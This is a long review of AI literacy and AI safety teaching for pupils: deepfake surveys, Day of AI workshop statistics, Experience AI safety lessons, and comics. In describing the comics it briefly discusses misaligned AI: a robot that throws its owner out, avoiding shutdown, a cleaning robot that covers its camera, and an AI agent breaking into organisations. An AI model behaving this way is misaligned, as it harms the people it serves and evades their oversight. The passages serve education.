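The researchers did not ask what the deepfakes showed, so it is hard to tell how alarming these figures are. The survey's definition covers both a fake nude of a classmate and a clip of the prime minister singing a pop song. More pupils also said they had shared a deepfake than said they had seen their friends make or share one (13.7%), which is odd because most teenagers have more than one friend. Bergh and colleagues warn that the figures for making and sharing may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

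UNICEF Australia (2025) commissioned a national YouGov poll of 2,033 Australians aged 13 to 17, in which a similar share, 15%, had seen friends make or share deepfakes. But only 56% had come across deepfakes at all (Robertson, 2025), so 82.4% is probably too high for the country as a whole. Neither figure includes deepfakes that pupils mistook for real.

In a second study by largely the same team, *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, Renzella, Bergh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 boys and 100 girls before a one-day workshop at two co-educational schools in regional New South Wales. They found that 23.2% of the boys had shared a deepfake, against 10.0% of the girls, while girls were more likely to have reported one (24.0% against 14.1%). Boys were also more likely to say they had made one (10.1% against 4.0%), though that difference could be due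 to chance. They recommend deepfake lessons aimed particularly at boys.

There are good reasons to teach this age group about deepfakes. Deepfake abuse is worst in Years 7 to 9, according to the eSafety Youth Council's *The Digital Landscape* (2026), a newsletter from young advisers to Australia's online safety regulator. Teachers can also tell frightened students that explicit deepfakes are illegal and that they can report them to the regulator.

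It is unknown whether the workshop gets this across, because both studies report results on deepfakes only from before the lessons. The second survey could have repeated the questions about reporting a deepfake and about what to do if you are the subject of one, although the proportion of pupils who had ever passed one on could not fall within a day. A better question would describe a fake picture going round a class chat and ask pupils to list the first three things they would do. Measuring behaviour would require asking pupils a term later what they had shared in the past month.

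Students who learn how digital media work may not change their behaviour. Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 10 to 17. Those who had more lessons on news and media knew more about digital media, but many who could correctly explain how a search engine or a social media algorithm works did not report checking information and sources online.

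### What changed during the day

Before and after the workshop, pupils said which of eight tools they thought used AI. These questions have fairly definite answers, so they are the closest the study comes to a test of knowledge.

| Tool | Said it uses AI, before | Said it uses AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 38.5% | 65.6% | +27.1 |
| Spotify | 60.5% | 76.7% | +16.2 |
| TikTok | 82.9% | 95.7% | +12.8 |
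| Face unlock on a phone | 60.0% | 71.2% | +11.2 |
| Google | 86.3% | 93.3% | +6.9 |
| Calculator | 28.8% | 30.1% | +1.3 |
| Microwave | 10.2% | 11.0% | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT | 94.1% | 93.3% | −0.9 |

Pupils seem to have learned that a program that picks films or songs for them is a form of AI. If they had simply learned to say that everything is AI, the figures for the calculator and the microwave should have risen too, but they barely changed. The gain is still narrow, because a pupil can tick "Netflix" without being able to say how it chooses what to show or why that might matter. Three in ten still thought a calculator uses AI, so many pupils did not clearly distinguish AI from ordinary software.

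For everything else, pupils rated themselves on five-point scales. The next table gives the size of the change as r.

| What pupils rated | r |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about AI | .445 |
| Understanding of how AI systems are trained | .399 |
| Understanding of AI's biases and errors | .302 |
| Confidence in using AI tools | .279 |
| Privacy skills on social media | .245 |
| Privacy skills in schoolwork | .218 |
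| Interest in a career in AI | .189 |
| Importance of consent to the use of data | .175 |
| Interest in a career in engineering | .119 |
| Interest in a career in computer science | .115 (as printed) |
| Worry about AI's effect on their own job | .106 |
| Belief that AI's effect on society will be positive | .094 (not significant) |

By Cohen's rule of thumb, the top three effects are medium and the rest are small, except the one in the last row, which is just short of small. If you drew one morning survey and one afternoon survey at random, the afternoon survey would show the higher rating of AI knowledge about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. It would show the higher interest in an AI career about 60% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no change.

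Pupils' written comments fit this pattern. Of the 133 who commented, 64% said the most useful part was learning how AI works or how engineers train it, topics all of them had covered. When the researchers asked for improvements, 45% wanted more hands-on work, and one pupil asked for "more activities and less talking".

### Working out an effect size by hand

Because the ratings did not follow a bell curve, Bergh and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which works with ranks instead of averages. They put all the answers to a question in order, from both surveys together, and checked whether the later ones tended to rank higher or lower than the earlier ones. The test gives a number, z, which measures how far the result lies from an even mixture, in units of the variation that chance would produce. But z also grows with the number of surveys. Four times as many pupils with the same pattern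 of answers would double it. Dividing by the square root of N, the total number of answers, removes that effect:

r = z / √N

For worry about jobs, the absolute value of z was 1.965, with 187 answers before the workshop and 157 after it. N is therefore 344, and r = 1.965 / √344 = .106, which matches the printed value.

The same calculation does not work for careers in computer science, where z was 2.831 and the printed r is .115. The z and r for careers in AI imply about 332 answers to that question, and the figures for engineering fit the same number. With 332 answers, r for computer science would be 2.831 / √332 = .155. An r of .115 would require about 606 answers, but the researchers had only 368 surveys. The printed .115 is probably a misprint for .155. The effect is small either way, but the correction would put computer science above engineering instead of just below it.

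The calculation also shows that the effects in the last two rows of the table are almost the same size, although the change in worry about jobs is statistically significant (p = .049) and the change in views of AI's effect on society is not (p = .090). Bergh and colleagues tested fifteen ratings this way, so one result just under .05 is unsurprising. The results suggest that a day of lessons on bias, privacy and misinformation did little to make pupils more hopeful or more fearful about AI.

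### How far to trust the surveys

The lack of a comparison group matters less here than it did for DAILy. Pupils took both surveys on the same day, so they had little time to learn about AI anywhere else. But Bergh and colleagues acknowledge that a same-day survey cannot show what pupils remembered a month later.

The larger weakness is that "AI knowledge" is self-reported, so the ratings do not show how much pupils learned or whether they understood it correctly. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports a mismatch between schoolteachers' self-rated and objectively measured AI literacy. If teachers misjudge their own AI literacy, twelve-year-olds probably do too. Three or four test questions about an unfamiliar system would have been more informative than the .445. Day of AI's claim that "understanding" rose from 20% to 64% in a ten-school pilot in New Zealand has a similar weakness, since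 Day of AI does not explain how it was measured.

The surveys were anonymous, and the researchers could not match a pupil's second survey to the first. They can compare the overall results but cannot tell whether many pupils moved up a little or a few moved up a lot, or whether some lost confidence. Treating the two sets of surveys as separate groups also makes the test less sensitive, because it ignores that most pupils completed both. If anything, this makes the large gains more credible, but it could hide a small real change in views about society. Pupils could have stayed anonymous and still been matched if each had written the same private code on both surveys, such as a birth date and the last letters of a surname.

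Matching each pupil's two surveys would also have shown who dropped out. Thirty-five pupils, all at one school, never handed in a second survey, and the researchers discarded seven more because the pupil had given the same answer throughout. That school had supplied 136 of the first surveys, so about a quarter of its pupils dropped out. If they were the bored ones, the afternoon results would look better than the morning results even if nobody had learned anything. Missing pupils can't account for the whole rise in the Netflix result. Even if all 42 had failed to recognise that Netflix uses AI, the share of pupils who recognised it would still have risen from 38.5% to 52%. They could much more easily account for the small changes in career interest.

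The researchers were also close to the programme. Natasha Banks, its director, is an author of both studies, as is Jake Renzella, whom UNSW (2024) named as leader of its project with the programme. Steele (2025) reports in *Boosting AI literacy in schools* that Google gave UNSW researchers a grant to develop teaching tools with Day of AI Australia. The researchers state, however, that money from Google.org and Microsoft did not pay for the research. Programme staff handed out and collected the surveys, which is awkward because the questions were, in effect, about whether the day went well. None of this suggests dishonesty, and Bergh and colleagues openly acknowledge most of the weaknesses above.

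An advertorial for the programme, *Students aren’t waiting for us to define AI literacy* (Education Review, 2026), presents the research as proof that "targeted AI education works". It says pupils gained a better understanding of training, bias and privacy risks, but doesn't mention that the pupils assessed their own understanding. A head teacher deciding whether to book a workshop would get a more accurate picture from the study.

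### Careers, and a difference between girls and boys

Interest in all three careers rose, but the effects were small. Bergh and colleagues think one day can be a "catalyst for interest" but is probably not enough to change what pupils go on to do, and that this would take longer and more sustained teaching.

The first part of that claim is fair for self-reported interest. The second part is a guess, since the researchers did not compare the workshop with anything longer. The much longer DAILy course did not raise pupils' interest in AI. A small effect on the day is also a poor guide to its later size. The interest might fade within days, or it might lead a few pupils to choose a computing course they would otherwise have ignored.

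The average may also combine different results for girls and boys. Before the workshop in the second study, girls rated their interest in an AI career at 1.55 out of 5 and boys at 2.06. After allowing for school and year group, Renzella and colleagues found that girls' interest rose by 0.45 after the workshop and boys' fell by 0.08, which left them roughly level. Girls' interest in computer science rose by 0.44 and boys' by 0.10, which narrowed the gap between them.

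Renzella and colleagues tested girls and boys separately. A significant gain for girls and a non-significant gain for boys do not prove that the workshop affected them differently. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a difference this large between their gains would be fairly unlikely by chance for AI careers (p ≈ .02), but not for computer science (p ≈ .17).

Missing surveys are a problem here too. The researchers had 29 fewer surveys from girls after the workshop than before it. If all 29 missing girls had circled the lowest answer that morning, their absence alone would have raised the girls' average to about 1.77, half of the gain. But the researchers also had 34 fewer surveys from boys, whose average did not rise, so this explanation works only if the missing surveys came from bored girls but not from bored boys.

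The second study may not be an independent check on the first. It used the same kind of anonymous survey, and the researchers left out single-sex schools, so they may have drawn on a larger collection that included some of the first study's pupils. Still, the two sets of results agree. About two-thirds of the pupils in the first study were girls, and if only girls gain, a mostly female group should show a small average rise like the one Bergh and colleagues found. Even after the workshop, average interest in an AI career in the second study was about 2 out of 5 for both sexes, which is closer to "not at all" than to "interested".

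## The Experience AI safety lessons from the Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind

The Raspberry Pi Foundation offers three sessions on AI safety, each of which fits into an hour, so a school can use one without setting aside a whole day for AI. The sessions are part of Experience AI, a free programme for pupils aged 11 to 14 that the foundation launched in April 2023 with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The main unit has six lessons on how AI works. In one of them, pupils train a program to tell apples from tomatoes and find that it makes mistakes when the training pictures are too limited. The safety sessions were added later with money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, according to the foundation's *Experience AI: How research continues to shape the resources*.

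### Three sessions and one of them in detail

Teachers can use the sessions in any order. Each one opens with a short explanation of what AI is and a video about one idea. The teacher then picks an activity, a discussion or both. All the activities are unplugged, meaning they are done without computers, so a class needs a screen only for the video. The table draws on the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide AI safety*.

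| Session | Main idea | Unplugged activities |
|---|---|---|
| Your data and AI | AI systems learn from data, including data that pupils give away | Finding out what an invented social media platform does with personal data; pitching an AI product with good data practices to an invented investor |
| Media literacy in the age of AI | AI makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce, so checking matters more | Deciding what to do with pieces of invented information; judging the sources that pupils use themselves |
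| Using AI tools responsibly | AI is a tool, and both users and developers have responsibilities | An escape-room contest about transparency, accountability and fairness; a poster of the pupil's own AI principles |

The video in the media literacy session shows how a generative AI tool turns a prompt into new media. It presents the tool as ordinary software, with an input and an output but no thoughts or motives. Pupils also learn that bias can affect what the tool produces, that misinformation is much older than AI, and that AI can help people fight it.

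The teacher might then run "Action plan", in which pupils decide whether to share, double-check or ignore pieces of invented information. In the other activity, "Trusted sources", they think about where they look for information for schoolwork, for news and in their free time. They work out which of those sources probably allow generative AI and whether that makes them less trustworthy. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Helping young people stay safe online in the age of AI* describes this as an alternative to labelling sources good or bad.

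For the discussion, the teacher can ask who creates misinformation and why, or who is responsible for checking facts. In one suggested format, pupils stand in different parts of the room depending on how much they agree with a statement, and can move if a classmate persuades them.

These activities teach pupils to ask where information came from, whereas DAILy teaches them visual clues for spotting deepfakes. "Action plan" would also make a decent test if a teacher kept back half of the items and had pupils sort them a month later. Some items would have to be true and worth sharing, because otherwise a pupil who had learned to distrust everything would get full marks.

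The foundation took advice on sensitive topics from the PSHE Association, a British body for personal, social and health education. Teachers agree ground rules with the class, including a right to pass on any question, and provide a box for anonymous questions. But the advice on sexual or otherwise inappropriate deepfakes may come too late for some pupils. The foundation's *Helping young people navigate AI safely* uses these deepfakes as an example of a subject a teacher might discuss with a 14-year-old but not with an 11-year-old. The eSafety Youth Council says the worst years for deepfake abuse begin at 12 or 13.

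### A broad definition of safety and a narrow set of lessons

The Raspberry Pi Foundation takes its definition of AI safety from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. The definition covers understanding, preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether or not anyone intended it. The harm may be physical, psychological, social or economic, and may affect anyone from one person to the whole world.

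Under this definition, a chatbot that leaks a girl's address and an advanced system that escapes human control are both safety problems. The sessions cover problems of the first kind but leave out alignment, loss of control, cyberattacks, and accidents with AI in hospitals or on roads. The vocabulary lists include deepfakes and recommendation systems but not AI agents, which can send messages or buy things on a user's behalf, so a teacher using the sessions today would need to add agents.

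Three hours of lessons for twelve-year-olds must leave out nearly all of AI safety, and it makes sense to begin with risks that pupils can do something about. But pupils may then believe they have covered the whole subject. The line about AI having no motives makes this more likely, as does the similar advice in the OECD and European Union's framework.

*Impact of Experience AI*, the Raspberry Pi Foundation's collection of comments on the earlier lessons, quotes a Malaysian pupil who reports a changed "mindset that AI is going to take over the world". The foundation presents this as a success, and perhaps it was if the pupil had been picturing an army of robots. But the published outline of those lessons includes no discussion of whether people could lose control of advanced AI, so the lessons gave the pupil little reason to believe or dismiss that possibility.

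### The pilot in eight Romanian schools

Asociația Techsoup, the foundation's partner in Romania, tried out the safety sessions in December 2024 and described the trial in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Teaching AI safety*. Eight computer science teachers taught about 340 pupils aged 13 to 18 at eight schools in villages and small towns. Techsoup first met the teachers online and phoned each of them to go through the videos and lesson plans and decide how to adapt them. The teachers then used videos, unplugged activities and discussions to cover data protection, fake news and responsible use of AI tools.

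Techsoup interviewed all eight teachers, observed two lessons, and collected pupils' views in surveys and focus groups. The teachers rated the materials very effective and liked having everything ready to use. One managed to keep her pupils off their phones for a whole lesson. Pupils said they had few adults to talk to about the AI tools they used, and most of those in the focus groups already used chatbots for most of their homework. One had never questioned AI "as long as it did my homework". After the session on data, another said "now I think twice before giving my data".

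This was a sensible way to find out whether teachers could use the lessons and pupils would tolerate them, and Techsoup passed the feedback on to the foundation before the final version. The feedback does not support Techsoup's description of the effect as "transformative", because Techsoup published no test results or survey figures and did not compare the pupils with an untaught class. The pupil who now thinks twice may well be sincere but may still click "Accept all". To see how pupils behave, a teacher could ask them a month later to sign up for an invented app and count how many of the optional boxes they fill in.

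The foundation wrote the sessions for pupils aged 11 to 14 and for teachers without a technical background. In the Romanian pilot, however, no pupil was under 13, and every teacher was a computing specialist who had a phone call with someone from Techsoup beforehand. Techsoup has since released the lessons for use in several subjects, including Romanian and foreign languages, according to Outsourcing Today's *Techsoup, in partnership with the Raspberry Pi Foundation, launches free educational resources*. The pilot provides little evidence of how well a French teacher, for example, could use them.

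### Nearly 24,000 pupils, but no test

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI impact report* (2026) covers the whole programme and gives no separate results for the safety sessions. By 16 February 2026, the foundation had trained just over 300 people from partner organisations, who had then trained more than 30,000 educators in 38 countries.

The main survey results are below. The figures for educators' own knowledge and confidence use the wording from the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI: Reaching millions of young people with AI literacy*, which is clearer.

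| Who answered | Sample | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Educators, after training | 16,955 | 93% knew more about AI concepts; 87% were more confident about teaching AI |
| Educators, in a later survey | 1,104 | 90% thought their pupils knew more about AI concepts |
| Pupils | 23,985 | 89% better understood what AI and machine learning are; 87% knew more about AI's benefits and risks |

The foundation gives no response rates, but its totals set rough limits on them. If each trained educator answered at most once, no more than about 57% answered the first survey. The later sample equals less than 4% of the number of educators trained, and the number of pupils equals less than 1% of the young people the foundation says those educators can reach.

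The 23,985 pupils are not a random sample, so the 89% cannot be assumed accurate to within half a percentage point, as it would be if they were. The foundation asks teachers to pass the survey on to their classes, and a teacher whose lesson went badly is less likely to do so. Surveying more pupils in the same way would not correct this bias.

The question is also too easy, because almost anyone who has sat through a lesson on AI can agree that they understand AI better. By February 2025, 90% of young people in countries with partner organisations had agreed with a similar statement, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI: The story so far*. A figure that stays at about 90% from year to year hardly helps the foundation decide whether a revised lesson is better than the old one.

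Teachers' confidence is an even less direct measure of what pupils learn. It matters because a nervous teacher may never give the lesson, but a teacher can also be confident and wrong, and pupils will then learn the mistake. The 90% of teachers who thought their pupils knew more gave more direct evidence, since they were assessing the pupils, but they were also assessing their own lessons.

The figure of 2.9 million is an estimate of how many young people the trained educators "can reach", although the wording in the summary a few pages later is "reaching". *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, April 2026), whose authors include staff from the foundation and Google, gives a different measure, an estimated 2 million learners already reached. To count pupils taught, the foundation would need to know which teachers gave a lesson, which lesson they gave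 and how many children were in the room.

Dividing the foundation's estimates by the number of educators shows how much depends on the assumptions behind them.

| Estimate | Educators | Young people | Young people per educator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educators who had downloaded lessons, February 2025 | 7,000 | 1.2 million | 171 |
| Educators trained, February 2026 | 30,000 | 2.9 million | 97 |
| Educators trained, later in 2026 | 50,000 | 4.8 million | 96 |
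| Plan for Australia and New Zealand by 2028 | 5,000 | 150,000 | 30 |

The last two rows come from the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Supporting AI education for 150,000 learners in Aotearoa New Zealand and Australia*. At 30 pupils per educator, the 50,000 trained so far could reach 1.5 million young people instead of 4.8 million. The higher figure is possible, since a secondary teacher with several classes may well see a hundred pupils a week. But it includes pupils whose teachers took the training and never used it, and it leaves out some who had a lesson, such as those whose teachers downloaded the materials without training.

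No published evaluation of Experience AI appears to test what pupils know or compare them with pupils who did not take the lessons. The Raspberry Pi Foundation describes its evaluation as rigorous, but the lesson observations, focus groups and surveys it draws on cannot show how much the lessons taught. The foundation is now trying out a way of collecting pupils' assessment results, which would be a real improvement. Its *Code Club annual survey report 2025* (2025) cites a stronger kind of study, an independent evaluation of the foundation's coding clubs by Durham University.

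The expansion in Australia and New Zealand would be a good opportunity for a randomised trial. The foundation can't train 5,000 teachers at once, so it could draw lots to decide which schools go first, then test pupils in both groups before the remaining schools begin. Under the assumptions used in the after-school course example, about 42 classes would be enough, a tiny part of the programme.

### An AI company's part in lessons about AI

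Google has a commercial interest in what pupils think of AI. Natasha Singer, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote a 2026 book on technology companies in American schools, said in Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026) that Google has a division that sells technology to schools. Schools that use its apps also get its chatbot, Gemini. According to kconrad's *When Google brought its monorail to my campus*, NBC News reported in January 2026 on internal Google documents about schools as a "pipeline of future users".

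Singer argues more broadly that technology companies' training can be useful to teachers and still work as marketing, because it gives a simple, positive picture and plays down the risks. Infobae's *Cómo Google y Microsoft se instalaron en las escuelas de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the comparison made alongside this criticism, that few schools would let Exxon Mobil design their environmental science course. Catherine Buckler, who leads on education technology at an English school, argues that teachers should read companies' material about AI in education as persuasion. The Oxford Internet Institute wants academics, charities and teachers to shape England's digital literacy curriculum, and thinks commercial interests have had too much influence in the past.

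All of them are writing about the industry's role in general, not about Experience AI. There is also a reasonable case for accepting the industry's help. Robin Lake, who directs an American research centre on public education, warned in an article carried by The Independent that the companies "have a stake", but the article also notes that they can help AI literacy teaching grow quickly. Few school systems could themselves have paid for training in 38 countries.

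Lee and colleagues report that Google DeepMind paid for the first Experience AI lessons and supplied expert advice and examples, while the Raspberry Pi Foundation led the writing. They acknowledge power dynamics in partnerships between researchers and technology companies. According to the foundation's *Experience AI: Making AI relevant and accessible*, fifteen Google DeepMind scientists and engineers contributed to the original lessons. At the end of the main unit, pupils hear from people who work at Google DeepMind.

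In the safety sessions, pupils discuss why companies value their data, hear that marketing often makes AI seem human, and list what they expect of developers. This content is not advertising, and it partly answers another of the Oxford Internet Institute's worries, that literacy lessons can make young people responsible for faults in the products. The sessions leave out alignment, but so do the official frameworks, so the omission does not show that Google kept it out.

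The choice of examples is harder to defend, because pupils investigate an invented platform, pitch to an invented investor and compete to join an invented company. DAILy's pupils, by contrast, examine Google's search engine and YouTube, which Google owns. There are innocent reasons for inventing companies, since the PSHE Association recommends fictional cases for sensitive subjects and invented companies suit an international audience. But pupils then practise criticising invented companies rather than real ones. A teacher could fix this by handing out the real terms and conditions of an app the class uses.

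The sessions also tend to treat pupils as customers. The Raspberry Pi Foundation describes AI safety as helping young people to become "informed consumers of AI tools", and the first aim of the session on responsible use is for pupils to choose tools they might want. *AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power* (2026) objects to this kind of aim because pupils should learn to criticise the technology and help shape their schools' policy on it. The poster of AI principles partly addresses this objection, but discussing whether a company should release a product at all would do more.

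The Raspberry Pi Foundation answers doubts about its independence mainly by pointing to research. It says its research centre mapped more than 500 resources for teaching AI and found that most were one-off activities. The centre sorts the subject into four levels: social and ethical questions, applications, the models behind them, and how those models work. The foundation used this scheme to balance the main lessons, and it follows a rule against wording that makes AI sound human. The centre is part of the University of Cambridge, though its team includes people from the foundation, according to the foundation's *2025 highlights from the Raspberry Pi Computing Education Research Centre*.

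That is a better basis than most free lessons have. But it is mainly research on how to teach AI, and the concern about Google is which risks the lessons include and who makes the final decision about them. Some teachers seem to take the company's name as a guarantee. Kim Williams, head of computing at an English school, told the Raspberry Pi Foundation that using lessons from Google DeepMind and the foundation was reassuring because "we know we're on the right track". Teachers would have more reason for that trust if the foundation published the changes Google DeepMind asked for and invited reviewers with no Google funding to look for missing risks.

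## Comics about AI and AI safety

A pupil can read a comic at home, without a trained teacher or a free hour in the school timetable, so comics could reach children whose schools never book a workshop. Comic writers can also cover whatever they like. Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, for example, explains alignment at length, which DAILy, the Australian workshops and the Experience AI sessions do not.

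### A guide made with teenage programmers

Case, known for interactive explainers and online mini-games, made the guide with Hack Club (2024), a worldwide community run by and for teenage programmers. FlowingData's *Readable and informative AI safety guide* (2024), a short notice on a data visualisation site, also describes the two as collaborating. The collaboration doesn't show how many teenagers have read the guide or whether any school uses it.

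The guide is a long illustrated essay. Case published the introduction and first part in May 2024, the second part in August 2024 and the third in December 2025. Comic strips about a character called Robot Catboy Maid break up the text, and readers can click some phrases to open longer explanations.

Case uses "AI safety" as a catch-all term. The introduction covers people who misuse AI, such as a cult that designs viruses or a government that hunts down protesters, and AI systems that cause unintended harm. Case then divides the alignment problem into parts.

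| Part of the problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Humane values | Nobody has settled which values an AI system should serve |
| "Logic" | The system reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted; avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help it with almost any goal |
| "Intuition" | The system learns human prejudices; people can't check how it reaches its answers; it fails in unfamiliar situations; it keeps its skills but its goals go wrong |

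"Logic" here means working step by step, as in solving a maths problem, and "intuition" means recognising something all at once, such as a cat in a picture. Case thinks the last failure in the table may be worse than an ordinary breakdown that leaves a system useless, because a system that keeps its skills can pursue the wrong goal very well.

The guide covers most of what the OECD and European Union's framework leaves out, including the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. But it is long, and it discusses terrorism and human extinction alongside jokes. It is probably better suited to a fifteen-year-old who already likes computers than to a class of eleven-year-olds.

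### The robot that cleaned the house

In one of the first strips in the Hack Club guide, a character called Ham the Human tells the robot to "keep this house clean". The robot works out that humans cause the mess, concludes that it should get rid of them, and throws Ham out of the house.

The comic shows goal misspecification in a few panels. Each step of the robot's reasoning is sound, since people do make a mess and an empty house stays cleaner. The fault is in Ham's order, which doesn't mention that Ham wants to go on living there because that seems too obvious to say. Readers get the joke by filling in the missing part themselves, and a teacher can then ask them to state it.

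Teachers can also use the strip to explain why the problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose the robot can do three things, and a class scores each for cleanliness.

| What the robot does | Cleanliness out of 10 | Effect on Ham |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies up once a day | 7 | Comfortable |
| Follows Ham around with a vacuum cleaner | 8 | Irritated |
| Throws Ham out | 10 | Homeless |

A robot that aims only for the highest score will choose the third option if it can. If it is too weak to lift Ham, it will choose the second, and the badly worded order will do little harm. A stronger robot with the same goal will make Ham homeless. Pupils could then try to repair the order. If someone adds "and Ham must stay in the house", a classmate could point out that the robot might lock Ham in a cupboard.

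The cleaning robot that covers its own camera gets a good score even though the house is dirty. In Case's strip the house is clean, but something the goal did not cover is damaged. Both are examples of goal misspecification, and a pupil who has seen only one may not recognise the other.

A pupil who uses chatbots may object that no modern AI system would interpret "keep this house clean" as "evict the owner". This is a good objection to the strip, and Case's own short history of AI links this kind of mistake to older systems, which could reason but had no common sense. It is a weaker objection to the worry about alignment, because a system can represent what people want even if its training has not made it act accordingly. A teacher would need a second example to explain this case of intact skills and broken goals.

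A smaller problem is that the drawing gives the robot a face and a train of thought, which makes it look like something with wishes of its own. The official framework teaches pupils to doubt that AI has wishes. Case explains in the text that the risk does not depend on AI becoming conscious or wanting power, but a child who sees only the strip, on a slide or a friend's phone, will miss that explanation.

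### Explaining a view and arguing for it

Case calls the guide "slightly opinionated". One early reader admired it overall but objected that much of it argues that AI safety is important instead of explaining a subject, and that this makes the flashcards a distraction.

The objection is fair, because Case has taken a side. Much of the introduction rebuts five "misconceptions", including the ideas that AI safety is a fringe concern and that people worried about AI ignore its benefits. Case names prominent researchers who take the risk seriously, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and mentions two who disagree, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, in a single bracketed paragraph. Case does admit that listing experts is an appeal to authority, tells readers that they have to understand the subject for themselves, and spends several paragraphs on the good that AI could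 do in medicine.

The optional flashcards use spaced repetition, in which a learner reviews each card shortly before they would otherwise forget it. If the gap doubles each time, reviews fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and Case calculates that fifteen of them could in theory fix a fact in memory for ninety years. The method works very well for vocabulary but is less suitable for disputed claims, because a pupil who rehearses a conclusion becomes surer of it without acquiring better reasons. Case acknowledges that even the division of the problems into logic and intuition is a personal view of the field, so a pupil who memorises it may not find it in other books.

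Pupils who use the flashcards may also remember facts about AI after they have gone out of date. In May 2024 Case wrote that image generators could not reliably draw four objects in the right arrangement, and in December 2025 added a note that this was now false. The 2024 text also says that current AI is not a huge threat to jobs or safety, apart from deepfake scams. Case later added news of an AI agent that had broken into technology companies and government agencies, which fits poorly with that claim. A teacher using the guide now should tell pupils when each passage was written.

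The guide can still be used in schools, which often teach from persuasive writing. A class could read the five rebuttals, find the claims that LeCun or Mitchell would dispute, and look up what they have written. This would teach pupils to assess an argument, which is harder than remembering one and probably more useful.

### Comics about bias, responsibility and everyday AI

The comics produced by universities are closer to ordinary AI literacy. In *We Are AI*, Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues (2025) describe a free public course from New York University with a comic of the same name, which readers can download in English, Spanish or Ukrainian. There is one volume for each of the five modules:

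1. **Algorithms.** Learners write a recipe for chicken noodle soup and discuss why no recipe is best for everyone, much as DAILy's pupils do with sandwiches.
2. **Learning from data.** They look at smart lights and at systems that detect credit card fraud, and find that the mistakes a system avoids depend on the goals people set for it.
3. **Ethics.** They criticise the idea that a self-driving car could settle moral questions by arithmetic.
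4. **Bias.** They try out a deliberately unfair hiring system for an invented company.
5. **Responsibility.** They consider whether a child protection agency should use software to estimate which children are in danger.

One comic panel shows a police line-up of everyone who might be to blame when AI causes harm. It illustrates the course's main message, that everyone shares responsibility for how society uses AI. The second module comes closest to discussing alignment, but the course is about people's choices and does not cover AI systems that escape human control.

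The course is for adults with no technical background. Stoyanovich and colleagues tried it with 15 librarians and other staff in New York in summer 2023, and with 26 at the university's Abu Dhabi campus that autumn. Participants rated their own understanding of AI out of ten before and after five 90-minute sessions. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in New York and from 4.19 to 5.89 in Abu Dhabi. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate.

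The reported completion rates of 92.3% and 85.7% leave out people who skipped the first survey. Of everyone on the course, 12 of 15 (80%) and 18 of 26 (69%) filled in both surveys. A larger problem in judging the comic is that participants also watched videos, did exercises and talked to one another for more than seven hours, so the ratings can't show how much of the gain came from the illustrations. One participant said the illustrations made AI "seem not so complicated", which is a good reason to keep them, but children may respond differently from volunteers who work in a library.

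The University of Granada's comic is aimed at younger readers. Óscar Huertas Rosales introduces its hero, Kai, who has just left secondary school and is nervous about university. Over twelve short chapters, Kai has adventures with three friends: Jose, who prefers role-playing games to new technology; Alex, who loves technology; and Sofia, who reads a lot. He also has WAT, an AI assistant that looks after his health. Each chapter comes with an explanatory text, activities and a reading list. The themes include bias, whether a machine can make ethical decisions, and who is responsible when it gets one wrong.

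Presenting WAT as one of Kai's companions is risky. Teachers and others who commented on the official framework worried about children becoming attached to companion apps, and the comic begins with a boy whose AI system is always with him. WAT could also be a good way to introduce the subject. A teacher might ask what a health assistant needs to know about Kai, who else can see that information, and what Kai would do if WAT and his doctor disagreed.

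The first classroom activity is a 45-minute debate. The teacher asks whether pupils have used AI tools, whether AI helps or harms people, and what bad consequences it could have, then writes their ideas on the board. Huertas Rosales says that comics combine words with pictures and make AI feel familiar, which are both reasons to expect children to learn from Kai's story. The teacher could begin to test this with a crude pre/post survey, which would take almost no effort, by photographing the board and asking the same questions after the twelfth chapter.

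Schools in the San Francisco Bay Area reportedly use AI safety comics by Aashka Patel, who also runs workshops. The report is unconfirmed, and use in schools would not show what pupils had learned from the comics.

### A dystopian comic and fifty adult readers

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How do science comics convey scientific information*, Yi (2025) tested a comic about AI without an accompanying course. *Black Box* is set in a future society where an AI system gives every citizen a score. The system labels an elderly man who needs four chemotherapy sessions a month a "medical resource abuser", and he loses his right to treatment. A journalist called Astraea tries to appeal on his behalf and learns that only 12% of similar appeals succeed. Her own score then falls. A former engineer helps her discover that the system relies on twenty-year-old data about insurance fraud and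 is lenient towards certain groups. After a public outcry, the government makes the system's owners disclose how it works and lets people appeal to a human being.

In her final speech, Astraea blames powerful people who exploited flaws they knew about, so the story is mainly about bias and misuse. But the old man's case would also work in a lesson on goal misspecification, because his illness counts against him in a score meant to catch fraud.

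Yi recruited readers through social media and got 50 complete responses in a week. All the readers were at least 20 years old, and more than 80% had a master's degree or higher. They answered the same seven questions before and after reading the comic. The study had no comparison group, but this matters little when people answer twice in one sitting.

On the three questions about knowledge, the average score rose from 3.81 to 3.89 out of 5 (p = 0.264). Scores rose for 23 readers, fell for 16 and stayed the same for 11. Yi's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.22 for the average change. The comic may therefore have had a small effect on these answers or none, but a large effect is unlikely.

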